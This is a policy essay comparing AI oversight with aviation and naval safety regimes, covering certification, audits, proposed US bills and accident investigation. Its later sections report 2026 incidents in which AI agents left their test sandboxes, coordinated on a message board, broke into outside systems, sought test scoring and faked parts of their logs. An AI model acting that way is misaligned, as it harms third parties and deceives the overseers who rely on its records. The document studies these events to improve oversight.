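Civil aviation has no single buyer with the Navy's power, so the power to refuse a design comes from the law. An American airline cannot fly a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. But the FAA has far fewer engineers than the manufacturers do, and for decades it has appointed some of the manufacturers' own employees to make checks on its behalf.

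About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work while the company was developing the 737 MAX. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people. The FAA kept more of the work at first, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS could originally move it by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A wrong reading from a single sensor could activate MCAS.

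Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would react to a false activation of MCAS within about four seconds, but in 2012 one of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1m off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. The FAA group that decided on pilot training knew only about the weaker version of MCAS, and agreed to leave the system out of the manual. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the group, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

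A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had repeatedly triggered MCAS. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

Delegation alone does not explain the crashes. The FAA delegated heavily throughout the period between February 2009 and the first MAX crash, when US passenger airlines had only one passenger death in an accident. But the FAA failed to learn that a minor system had become dangerous. It depended on Boeing to say which changes deserved attention. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who made checks for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

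Congress responded in 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and giving the FAA more control over who carries out checks on its behalf. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 in flight. The FAA then put more of its own inspectors in Boeing's factory and limited how many aircraft the company could build each month.

### Who can refuse an AI model

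The Navy is the only customer for American nuclear submarines, so a shipyard that rejects SUBSAFE has no other buyer. The Pentagon's position is much weaker when it buys a general-purpose AI model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy document from November 2026, reports that the Pentagon spent nearly $200m in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work quickly. That is a modest sum for a developer worth a trillion dollars. Federal purchasing rules have also long directed agencies that buy commercial products to rely on the seller's own quality system, unless inspection during production is customary in that market.

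The best-known dispute over terms was about what the Pentagon could do with a model. AIChief's *Senate Democrats push to enshrine Anthropic's AI guardrails on weapons, surveillance* reports that Anthropic insisted the Pentagon not use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while OpenAI signed a deal. The administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and when the article was written, Anthropic was waiting for a court to decide whether to block the designation. Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of trying to kill the company.

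So the government can punish a supplier severely, and having several suppliers helps it do so. But a buyer's power improves safety only if the buyer wants to use it for that, and in this case the seller wanted tighter limits than the buyer did. The episode also doesn't show that the Pentagon could make a developer hand over its training records or rebuild a model that failed an inspection.

Other customers can also refuse a model, but with less effect. A hospital might reject a model that leaves out allergies, but it has little interest in whether the same model could help someone make a nerve agent. The people at risk from that would be strangers to the hospital, and only a government is likely to refuse a model on their behalf. The European Commission already has the power to restrict a model's access to the market, whereas the United States has no federal licence for AI models.

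A government with such a power can use it faster against some AI products than against aircraft, because a developer can switch off an online service within minutes. But no regulator can shut down every copy of a model that people have downloaded, so inspection of a downloadable model has to come before its release.

### What an inspector could check

Some of SUBSAFE's methods would work well inside an AI company. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint of the file containing a model's weights, and changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. An inspector could therefore confirm that a company released exactly the model it tested, with more certainty than the Navy has about a piece of steel. An inspector could also check who had access to the model, whether the monitoring software was running, and whether anyone had overruled the safety team.

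The ultrasound test, which showed the shipyard which joints were bad, is harder to replace because nobody has a comparable instrument for finding the dangerous part of a neural network. An inspector can verify that an AI company ran the tests it promised, but may not know whether those tests were enough.

Changes after certification are also a problem. The Navy knows which pipes a repair has disturbed, but further training may alter every weight in a model, and the effects can be surprising. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that further training on ordinary, harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. A developer that called such an update minor might be making Boeing's mistake without meaning to deceive anyone. The cautious rule is to repeat the important tests after any further training. This is easier for a model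 than for a submarine because a computer can run many of the tests overnight.

### Qualifying users and units

Military safety also depends on who is allowed to operate the equipment. According to a 2023 essay in TIME, the armed forces entrust powerful weapons to hundreds of thousands of people, most of them under 30. They must complete courses and apprenticeships and pass oral examinations before they may drive a ship, fire a weapon or carry out certain repairs. Checklists help qualified people when they are tired or bored.

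Units have to qualify as well. An aircraft carrier and its air wing must jointly show that they can launch and recover aircraft, because good pilots and a good ship's crew may still work badly together. Qualification is also separate from authority, so an officer qualified to launch weapons may still need the captain's permission to launch certain types.

The essay proposes a similar system for AI. People who want to use a model to design biological agents, for example, might need an identification number like a doctor's or a driver's, so that courts and the police could trace misuse. Organisations that run especially powerful systems would need their own qualification, and only authorised people could use those systems to make the most consequential decisions. Governments and professional bodies would begin by collecting reports of harm and running small trials.

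More than a billion people use AI, so giving everyone an oral examination is impractical. If each examination took an hour and an examiner could hold 1,500 a year, examining a billion people in a year would take about 670,000 examiners. Scale alone doesn't rule out licensing, since the United States licenses more than 230 million drivers. That works because driving is dangerous enough to justify the trouble, one test covers most of what drivers do, and police can stop drivers and check their licences. But most chatbot users are doing something harmless, and nobody can see whether a person running a downloaded model at home has a licence.

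Qualifying users makes more sense for a few dangerous abilities. American laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens must already register with the government, and their staff need security clearance from the FBI. A developer could use the same register to decide who may ask its online model detailed questions about those pathogens. Thousands of people would need approval instead of a billion, and most would already have it.

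*TIME*'s essay acknowledges that qualifications could keep people out of the field and make it less diverse, add bureaucracy, and differ between jurisdictions. They might also only inconvenience someone determined to do harm. The essay replies that the alternative, relying entirely on regulating the technology, would also be slow and bureaucratic. That is a fair reply for models behind an online service, but a criminal who can download an equally capable model can avoid the qualification requirement.

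For ordinary professional use, it is probably better to qualify the organisation than each user. A hospital could train its doctors to check AI summaries, then show how many missing allergies they catch when tested with realistic records at the end of a real shift. This would be closer to how a carrier and its air wing are qualified than giving each doctor an examination about AI.

### Assessors inside AI companies

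Outside inspectors have begun to work inside AI companies, mostly by invitation. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed range of questions and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

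This is much better than testing a finished model from outside, because an assessor who sees internal discussions may learn about a change like the one to MCAS. But the assessors cannot stop a release, and no law requires either company to renew the arrangement.

American bank examiners have a legal right to be in the bank and can order it to change, but even they can fail to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. They had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. An assessor without legal powers has little except publicity to make a company act.

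The White House has also favoured voluntary arrangements. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with it in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates they agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

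A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it a narrow task and meet the deadline. Outsiders also have trouble judging the government's work. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had still not published a voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August.

Most state laws on frontier AI rely on published safety plans and incident reports, but Illinois passed the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. California lawmakers want to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports.

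An annual audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models. If a developer releases a new model every two months, the auditor will have six to review, five of them already replaced. The audit could still reveal a habit of skipping tests, but it would not prevent the first harmful release.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills that were under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

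| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Control over release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Developers need approval before release | The government can block a model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

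A licence and a power to block differ most when the regulator is slow. Under a licensing law, an AI model stays off the market until someone approves it. If the government only has the power to block, the release goes ahead unless an official acts in time. American law already uses both approaches: an airliner needs approval first, while a carmaker certifies its own cars and the government can order a recall. Recalls work tolerably for cars because deaths from a defect accumulate gradually and the maker can repair the remaining cars. A downloadable AI model with a dangerous ability is more like an airliner.

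The SAFE AI draft is unusual in requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. This matters because an AI agent can do damage from inside the company that built it. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The draft combines this regulation with liability by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

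The original version of FRONTIER was different. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that it aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes its three tiers. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to publish information about it and report incidents. "Large" developers, with $50m in revenue and $1bn of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. The third tier covered "very large" developers.

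The July bill would have overridden state law in three areas. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law should replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Londono was responding to Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which called for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, as Stiffler (2026) reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations (ARI, 2026) instead asked Congress to set a minimum that states could add to. They also wanted the government, not the companies, to write the safety standards.

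An audit that satisfied the strictest state would often satisfy the others, though the companies' objection to 50 different rulebooks is partly valid. The greater danger is that a weak federal law would override a strong state law.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another proposal in September. They were discussing a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in federal court. The draft would have overridden state AI laws, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

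None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. President Trump strongly opposes regulating AI, as Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* notes. Overriding a veto would take at least 31 votes in the House and 11 in the Senate beyond the Democrats' own.

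### A hazard scale for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes giving federal agencies and national laboratories six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The framework models this scale on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their facilities and models, but would review only national security matters. Military AI would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before use, and contractors would have to disclose known risks. Contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability, which would narrow the protection they now have.

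The nuclear scale works because someone can weigh the hazardous material. Under a 1992 Department of Energy standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 were enough to put a facility in the lowest of three hazard categories, and 900 grams put it in the middle one. Likewise, a laboratory normally knows which virus is in its freezer. An AI developer's chance of finding a dangerous ability, by contrast, depends on how skilfully its testers look for it. The agencies could still write a useful scale for AI, but they would have to assign each model's level by judging test results, with a much larger margin for error.

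The framework also says that military AI has no equivalent of the standards and tests that a new weapon must pass. This is overstated for weapons that contain AI, because MIL-STD-882E and the Pentagon's 2024 testing manual apply to them. It is more accurate for a commercial chatbot that an intelligence analyst uses. The examiners would check whether safeguards match a model's risk, but the framework does not say whether they could stop the model's release. The SAFE AI draft is clearer on this point.

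### Capture, cost and delay

Josh Hawley's complaint that industries end up controlling their regulators applies to inspectors as well. An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it could lose the contract. QinetiQ, which was supposed to be independent, signed off the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports. A regulator could instead assign auditors to companies and pay them from a common fund that all developers pay into. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, limits how long each inspector may stay at one site so that they don't grow too close to the operator.

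Politicians can capture an inspector too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent. An administration could use such an arrangement to soften unwelcome findings if it opposes regulation, or to find fault with a company it is in dispute with. Publishing the test results would make both harder.

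Inspection also costs small companies proportionately more. If an audit cost $5m, it would take 10% of revenue from a company that brings in $50m a year, but 0.05% from one that brings in $10bn. This is why the sponsors of the July FRONTIER bill tied its heavier duties to large spending on AI research. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, presents this as a way to spare smaller innovators. A developer that met the $1bn threshold would be spending over $300m a year, so the audit would add less than 2%. The threshold answers most of the worry about entry barriers, but a company might build a dangerous model without spending enough to meet it.

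Delay is harder to avoid. A three-month review of a model that helps doctors delays the benefit to every patient, and regulators may be too cautious, as Chisholm warned. But people who want AI development to slow down see some delay as the purpose of the law. Legislation can also take effect too late. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

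The shortage of expertise may be the most serious obstacle. The Navy spent decades training engineers who could overrule a shipyard, and even the FAA struggled to keep up with Boeing. Most people who understand how to build a frontier model work for the companies that build them, often for far more than a government can pay. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and six companies are supposed to have found external auditors by the end of December. Schiff goes further in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), arguing that the law should require independent monitors at all the companies.

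Hiring former employees of the developers would help fill these posts, but it would make the inspectors somewhat less independent. David Robinson, for instance, oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI and later called for layers of safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power, in an essay summarised by Japan Today. An inspector with that background would know which documents to ask for. A legislature could also start with a narrow boundary, as the Navy did. A few dozen specialists could probably examine how six companies test whether their models help with biological weapons and how they contain their agents, but could not also check every use of every model.

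## Investigating accidents without assigning blame

Inspectors will miss some dangers, so aviation also depends on learning from accidents. After a crash, investigators have to find the cause before another aircraft fails in the same way, and the people who know most are often those who made the mistakes. They have good reason to say little if an honest answer could lose them their licence or cost their employer a lot of money. Aviation therefore separates the investigation of causes from punishment and lawsuits.

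### Annex 13 and the American safety board

The rules for investigating aircraft accidents come from Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. Under the current edition, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it may take part. A country that lost citizens can send an expert, who may visit the site and receives the final report, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. Having so many outsiders look at the evidence makes it harder for a government to hide a failure by its own airline.

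Annex 13 also restricts the release of some records, including witness statements and cockpit voice recordings (quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations*, 2022). A national authority can still release a record if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to future investigations.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil air accidents. It can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. It publishes a probable cause and makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to it. Federal law bars anyone from using the Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims and their families can still sue, and courts generally admit the investigators' factual records, but the plaintiffs have to find their own expert to explain what the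 facts mean.

The Board lets companies join an investigation because it needs the manufacturer's engineers, who know the aircraft best, but it excludes the companies' lawyers and insurers. It also controls what the companies may say. In June 2024 a Boeing executive gave reporters unreleased details about the panel that had blown out of a 737 that January, and described the investigation as a search for the person responsible for the work on the panel. The Board replied that it was looking for the cause, not a culprit, and cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering.

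### The Air Force's two inquiries

The US Air Force separates the two jobs even more sharply. After a serious crash, it normally appoints a safety board and then an accident board with different members.

| | Safety Investigation Board | Accident Investigation Board |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent the next crash | Give the public, the families and the courts an account of this one |
| Questions | Anything that bears on safety, including a witness's own mistakes and guesses | What happened and what the evidence supports; suspects must hear their legal rights first |
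| Promise to witnesses | The Air Force can promise that it won't use their statements to discipline them or release them for lawsuits | None, and witnesses testify under oath |
| Publication | Its analysis and recommendations stay within the military's safety organisation | Its report is public, with its president's opinion on the cause |

The safety board gives the accident board its physical evidence and factual records, such as maintenance logs and flight data, but withholds its confidential interviews and its conclusions. The accident board therefore has to question the witnesses again. Federal law also stops courts from treating the accident board's opinion on the cause as evidence.

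The Supreme Court unanimously let the Air Force keep the interviews secret in *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984). Captain Richard Hoover was severely injured when he ejected from an aircraft, and he sued the companies behind the ejection equipment. The companies wanted the statements that Hoover and the airman who maintained his parachute had given to safety investigators in confidence. The airman may well have had a mistake to admit, and the Air Force wanted others in that position to admit theirs in future investigations.

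But outsiders can't check the safety board's more candid inquiry. In November 2010 Captain Jeffrey Haney died in Alaska after his F-22 stopped supplying him with oxygen. The public board mainly blamed Haney for how he responded. In 2013 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the board's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Haney's family could not compare the public board's conclusion with the safety board's explanation, which was privileged. Military families can rarely sue the government, so the public report may be the only official explanation they get.

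### What confidential reporting has achieved

Accidents often follow similar mistakes that hurt nobody. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning TWA's.

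The FAA began collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one.

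Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before a 2001 law made reporting confidential and protected those who reported. In the year after, they filed about 980. The comparison is rough, but most of the increase probably came from controllers being more willing to report.

Reporting more near misses can make an organisation much more likely to learn of a fault before it causes an accident. Suppose a fault causes 20 near misses for each accident. If people report 2% of near misses, the organisation has about a 33% chance of hearing of the fault before the accident, compared with about 99% if they report 20%.

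This is good evidence that protection produces more reports, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents. Flying became much safer after 1976 for many reasons, and there is no comparable country without a reporting system to compare against. Reports also prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The safety board then found records of 15,214 earlier occasions, in a little over three years, when a helicopter and an airliner had come within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other there. The FAA had this information and had not moved the helicopter route.

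### Where protection stops

Safety specialists use the term *just culture* for a system that protects honest mistakes but not recklessness. Few people would protect a pilot who flies drunk, for instance, even if the pilot reports it the next morning. The European Union's aviation rules protect staff who make errors that fit their training and experience, but not staff who commit wilful misconduct or show a serious disregard of an obvious risk that someone in their position plainly should have avoided.

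The line is easy to apply in extreme cases. An engineer at an AI company who leaves a test computer connected to the internet by mistake should be able to say so without losing their job. A manager who knows that agents escaped from a test last week, and orders the same test to resume unchanged, should not get the same protection. In less clear cases, whether someone should be protected depends on what people knew at the time, and an investigator can establish that only by seeing internal messages and interviewing the people involved.

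### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026 AI companies had several incidents that would have been natural subjects for such an investigation. The best known began at OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

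- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it should not have had.
- On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after agents had overloaded an internal service. The leaders in charge did not know how significant the message board was. Staff repaired the service and the tests resumed.
- On 11 and 12 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
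- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which it had detected and stopped by itself.
- On 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm. The company made the connection to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in some of these runs, starting in April, Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic and a contractor, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines had internet access. The models had been told that they had no access, so they mostly took real companies for part of the exercise. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

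In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on a Medicare statistics website. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Albanese complained that the company took "way too long" to tell his government, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).

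| Victim | Intrusion | Company found it | Company told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | 19–20 July | By 21 July |
| Three organisations entered by Claude | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July |
| Australian government | June | August | 10 September |

There were other cases. Moon (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* that Britain's AI Security Institute reported harmful activity by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its own tests. Mission Local mentions incidents at Meta and a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May.

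Most of the delay came before the companies knew anything had happened. Anthropic told the victims within days of finding the intrusions, but by then the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Near-miss reporting is supposed to prompt this kind of search, although here it took a public hack to start one.

### What AI companies have to report

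None of this triggered California's incident-reporting law, SB 53. Mission Local reports that, at a hearing on 10 August, an official from the governor's emergency services office said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold". New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already imposes a reporting duty.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Article 55 |
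|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Largely follows California's definition | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
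| Who receives it | State emergency services office | An office in the state's financial regulator | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | A yearly anonymised summary | A yearly report | No automatic publication; officials must protect confidential information |
| Use in damages suits | No special bar | No special bar | No special bar |

California's definition of an incident depends mostly on the harm caused. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or $1bn in damage, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. If an agent shut down a hospital's network and the backup systems kept every patient alive, the developer might have nothing to report, but if one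 patient died, it would have 15 days to report it. American airlines, by contrast, must tell the safety board immediately about a flight-control failure or an in-flight fire, even if everyone lands safely.

The clause on deception might still have applied to OpenAI. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as excluded, but the test was meant to measure hacking, and researchers later found that some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The state official gave his view 16 days before those researchers published. Whether the faked logs materially increased catastrophic risk is debatable, but someone who had seen them should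 have made that judgment.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It was closer to aviation's approach because it would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if the harm had not yet happened.

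The EU's code comes closest to covering these cases, with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. A developer could argue that the exemption applies, even though a model's release status makes little difference to the people whose systems an agent enters.

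Shorter deadlines would have changed little in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI announced its role a day after making the connection, but they might have helped Australia. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called for companies to have a legal duty to write incident reports and to tell victims when an AI agent breaches their systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*. A duty to tell victims is easy to justify because they need to change their passwords.

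Confidentiality under these laws is also limited. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. Journalists therefore can't get the reports from the state, but someone suing the company could probably demand the same facts in court. California also protects whistleblowers who assess the risk of critical safety incidents for their employer, according to CalMatters (2025). This protection does much less for employees who want to report their own mistakes, as NASA's system was built to let people do, than for those who want to report the company.

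### Who investigated OpenAI

OpenAI investigated itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. Hugging Face wrote its own 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) describes. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and the outside researchers published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

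Three people spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. In July, OpenAI (2026) had given a different motive, saying that the models were after the test's solutions.

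AI accidents are easier to investigate in some ways. Unlike the pilots of crashed aircraft, many agents leave a written record of their reasoning, and researchers can rerun the same test many times with one safeguard changed. OpenAI did this and found that its normal product settings could make the agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure. But the records are not fully reliable, since about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some faked activity. The researchers also had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI to read it, and they warned that this AI was often unreliable.

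The terms were much weaker than those of an air accident investigation. OpenAI limited the study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in May. The researchers did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR said that the report noted any removal that was important to its conclusions. In the Boeing investigation, by contrast, the safety board controlled what the company could publish.

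METR acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and said this worry had influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not need an invitation, and so would have no reason to worry about this.

The most important question for a just culture, whether the leaders who handled the July outage understood what the other team had seen in May, is still open. Restarting the tests was an honest mistake and a failure of communication if they did not understand, and something much worse if they did. OpenAI has given its answer, but no outside investigator has published a check of it.

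METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 was already something like a near-miss database. It used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. But the companies contributed voluntarily, and an engineer at a company that declined would have had nowhere comparable to send a report.

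### What "went rogue" leaves out

News reports often say that an AI agent "went rogue". Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that this phrase presents a gap in human judgement as an act of the machine. People choose a model's training data, rank its answers, write its principles and decide what counts as unacceptable behaviour. If an investigation examines only the model, the company will fix the model, but the decisions that led to the failure will go unrecorded. Singhal wants incident reports to record who made those decisions as well as what the model did.

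OpenAI's account contains plenty of such decisions. Staff ran the tests without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. The company's monitoring of agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests, and OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Somebody also chose to keep giving agents the 198 tasks (of 898) that OpenAI's models had never solved, without an acceptable way to give up. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

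The model's behaviour still matters to an investigation. In Anthropic's incidents, an older model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer one stopped. Three cases are too few to show a trend, as Anthropic says, but an investigator who looked only at the managers would have missed this difference between the models.

Companies also have an interest in which explanation people accept. A company can protect its managers by blaming the model, or protect its product by blaming the test setup. Anthropic concluded that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of model alignment. That is plausible because the models had false instructions, but it is also the more comfortable conclusion for a company that sells them.

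An investigation can ask who made a decision without assigning blame, as air accident reports show. Investigators routinely describe a pilot's decision without naming the pilot, then ask why it seemed reasonable in the cockpit. Many inquiries once ended too early with a finding of "pilot error", and an inquiry into an AI incident can now end too early in the same way by concluding that the system "went rogue".

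### Lawsuits uncover facts and discourage reports

The strongest argument against shielding investigations from the courts is that lawsuits sometimes reveal what regulators miss. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 after the ignition switch in her Chevrolet slipped and cut the engine. Her parents sued General Motors. An engineer working for them compared old and new switches and discovered that the company had changed the part without changing the part number. General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars for the fault in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Federal safety officials had twice considered a formal investigation and decided against it.

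State attorneys general may play a similar role for AI. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama then opened its own investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California did too. These officials can demand the internal messages from May that METR did not examine. But their job is to find out whether someone broke the law, so OpenAI's employees will probably talk to them through lawyers.

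Companies know that a frank report can be used against them. After hackers stole data on about 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired a security firm to find out how. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court made the bank hand over the firm's report. The customers had a fair claim to it, but the ruling gives companies a reason to ask investigators to write less down.

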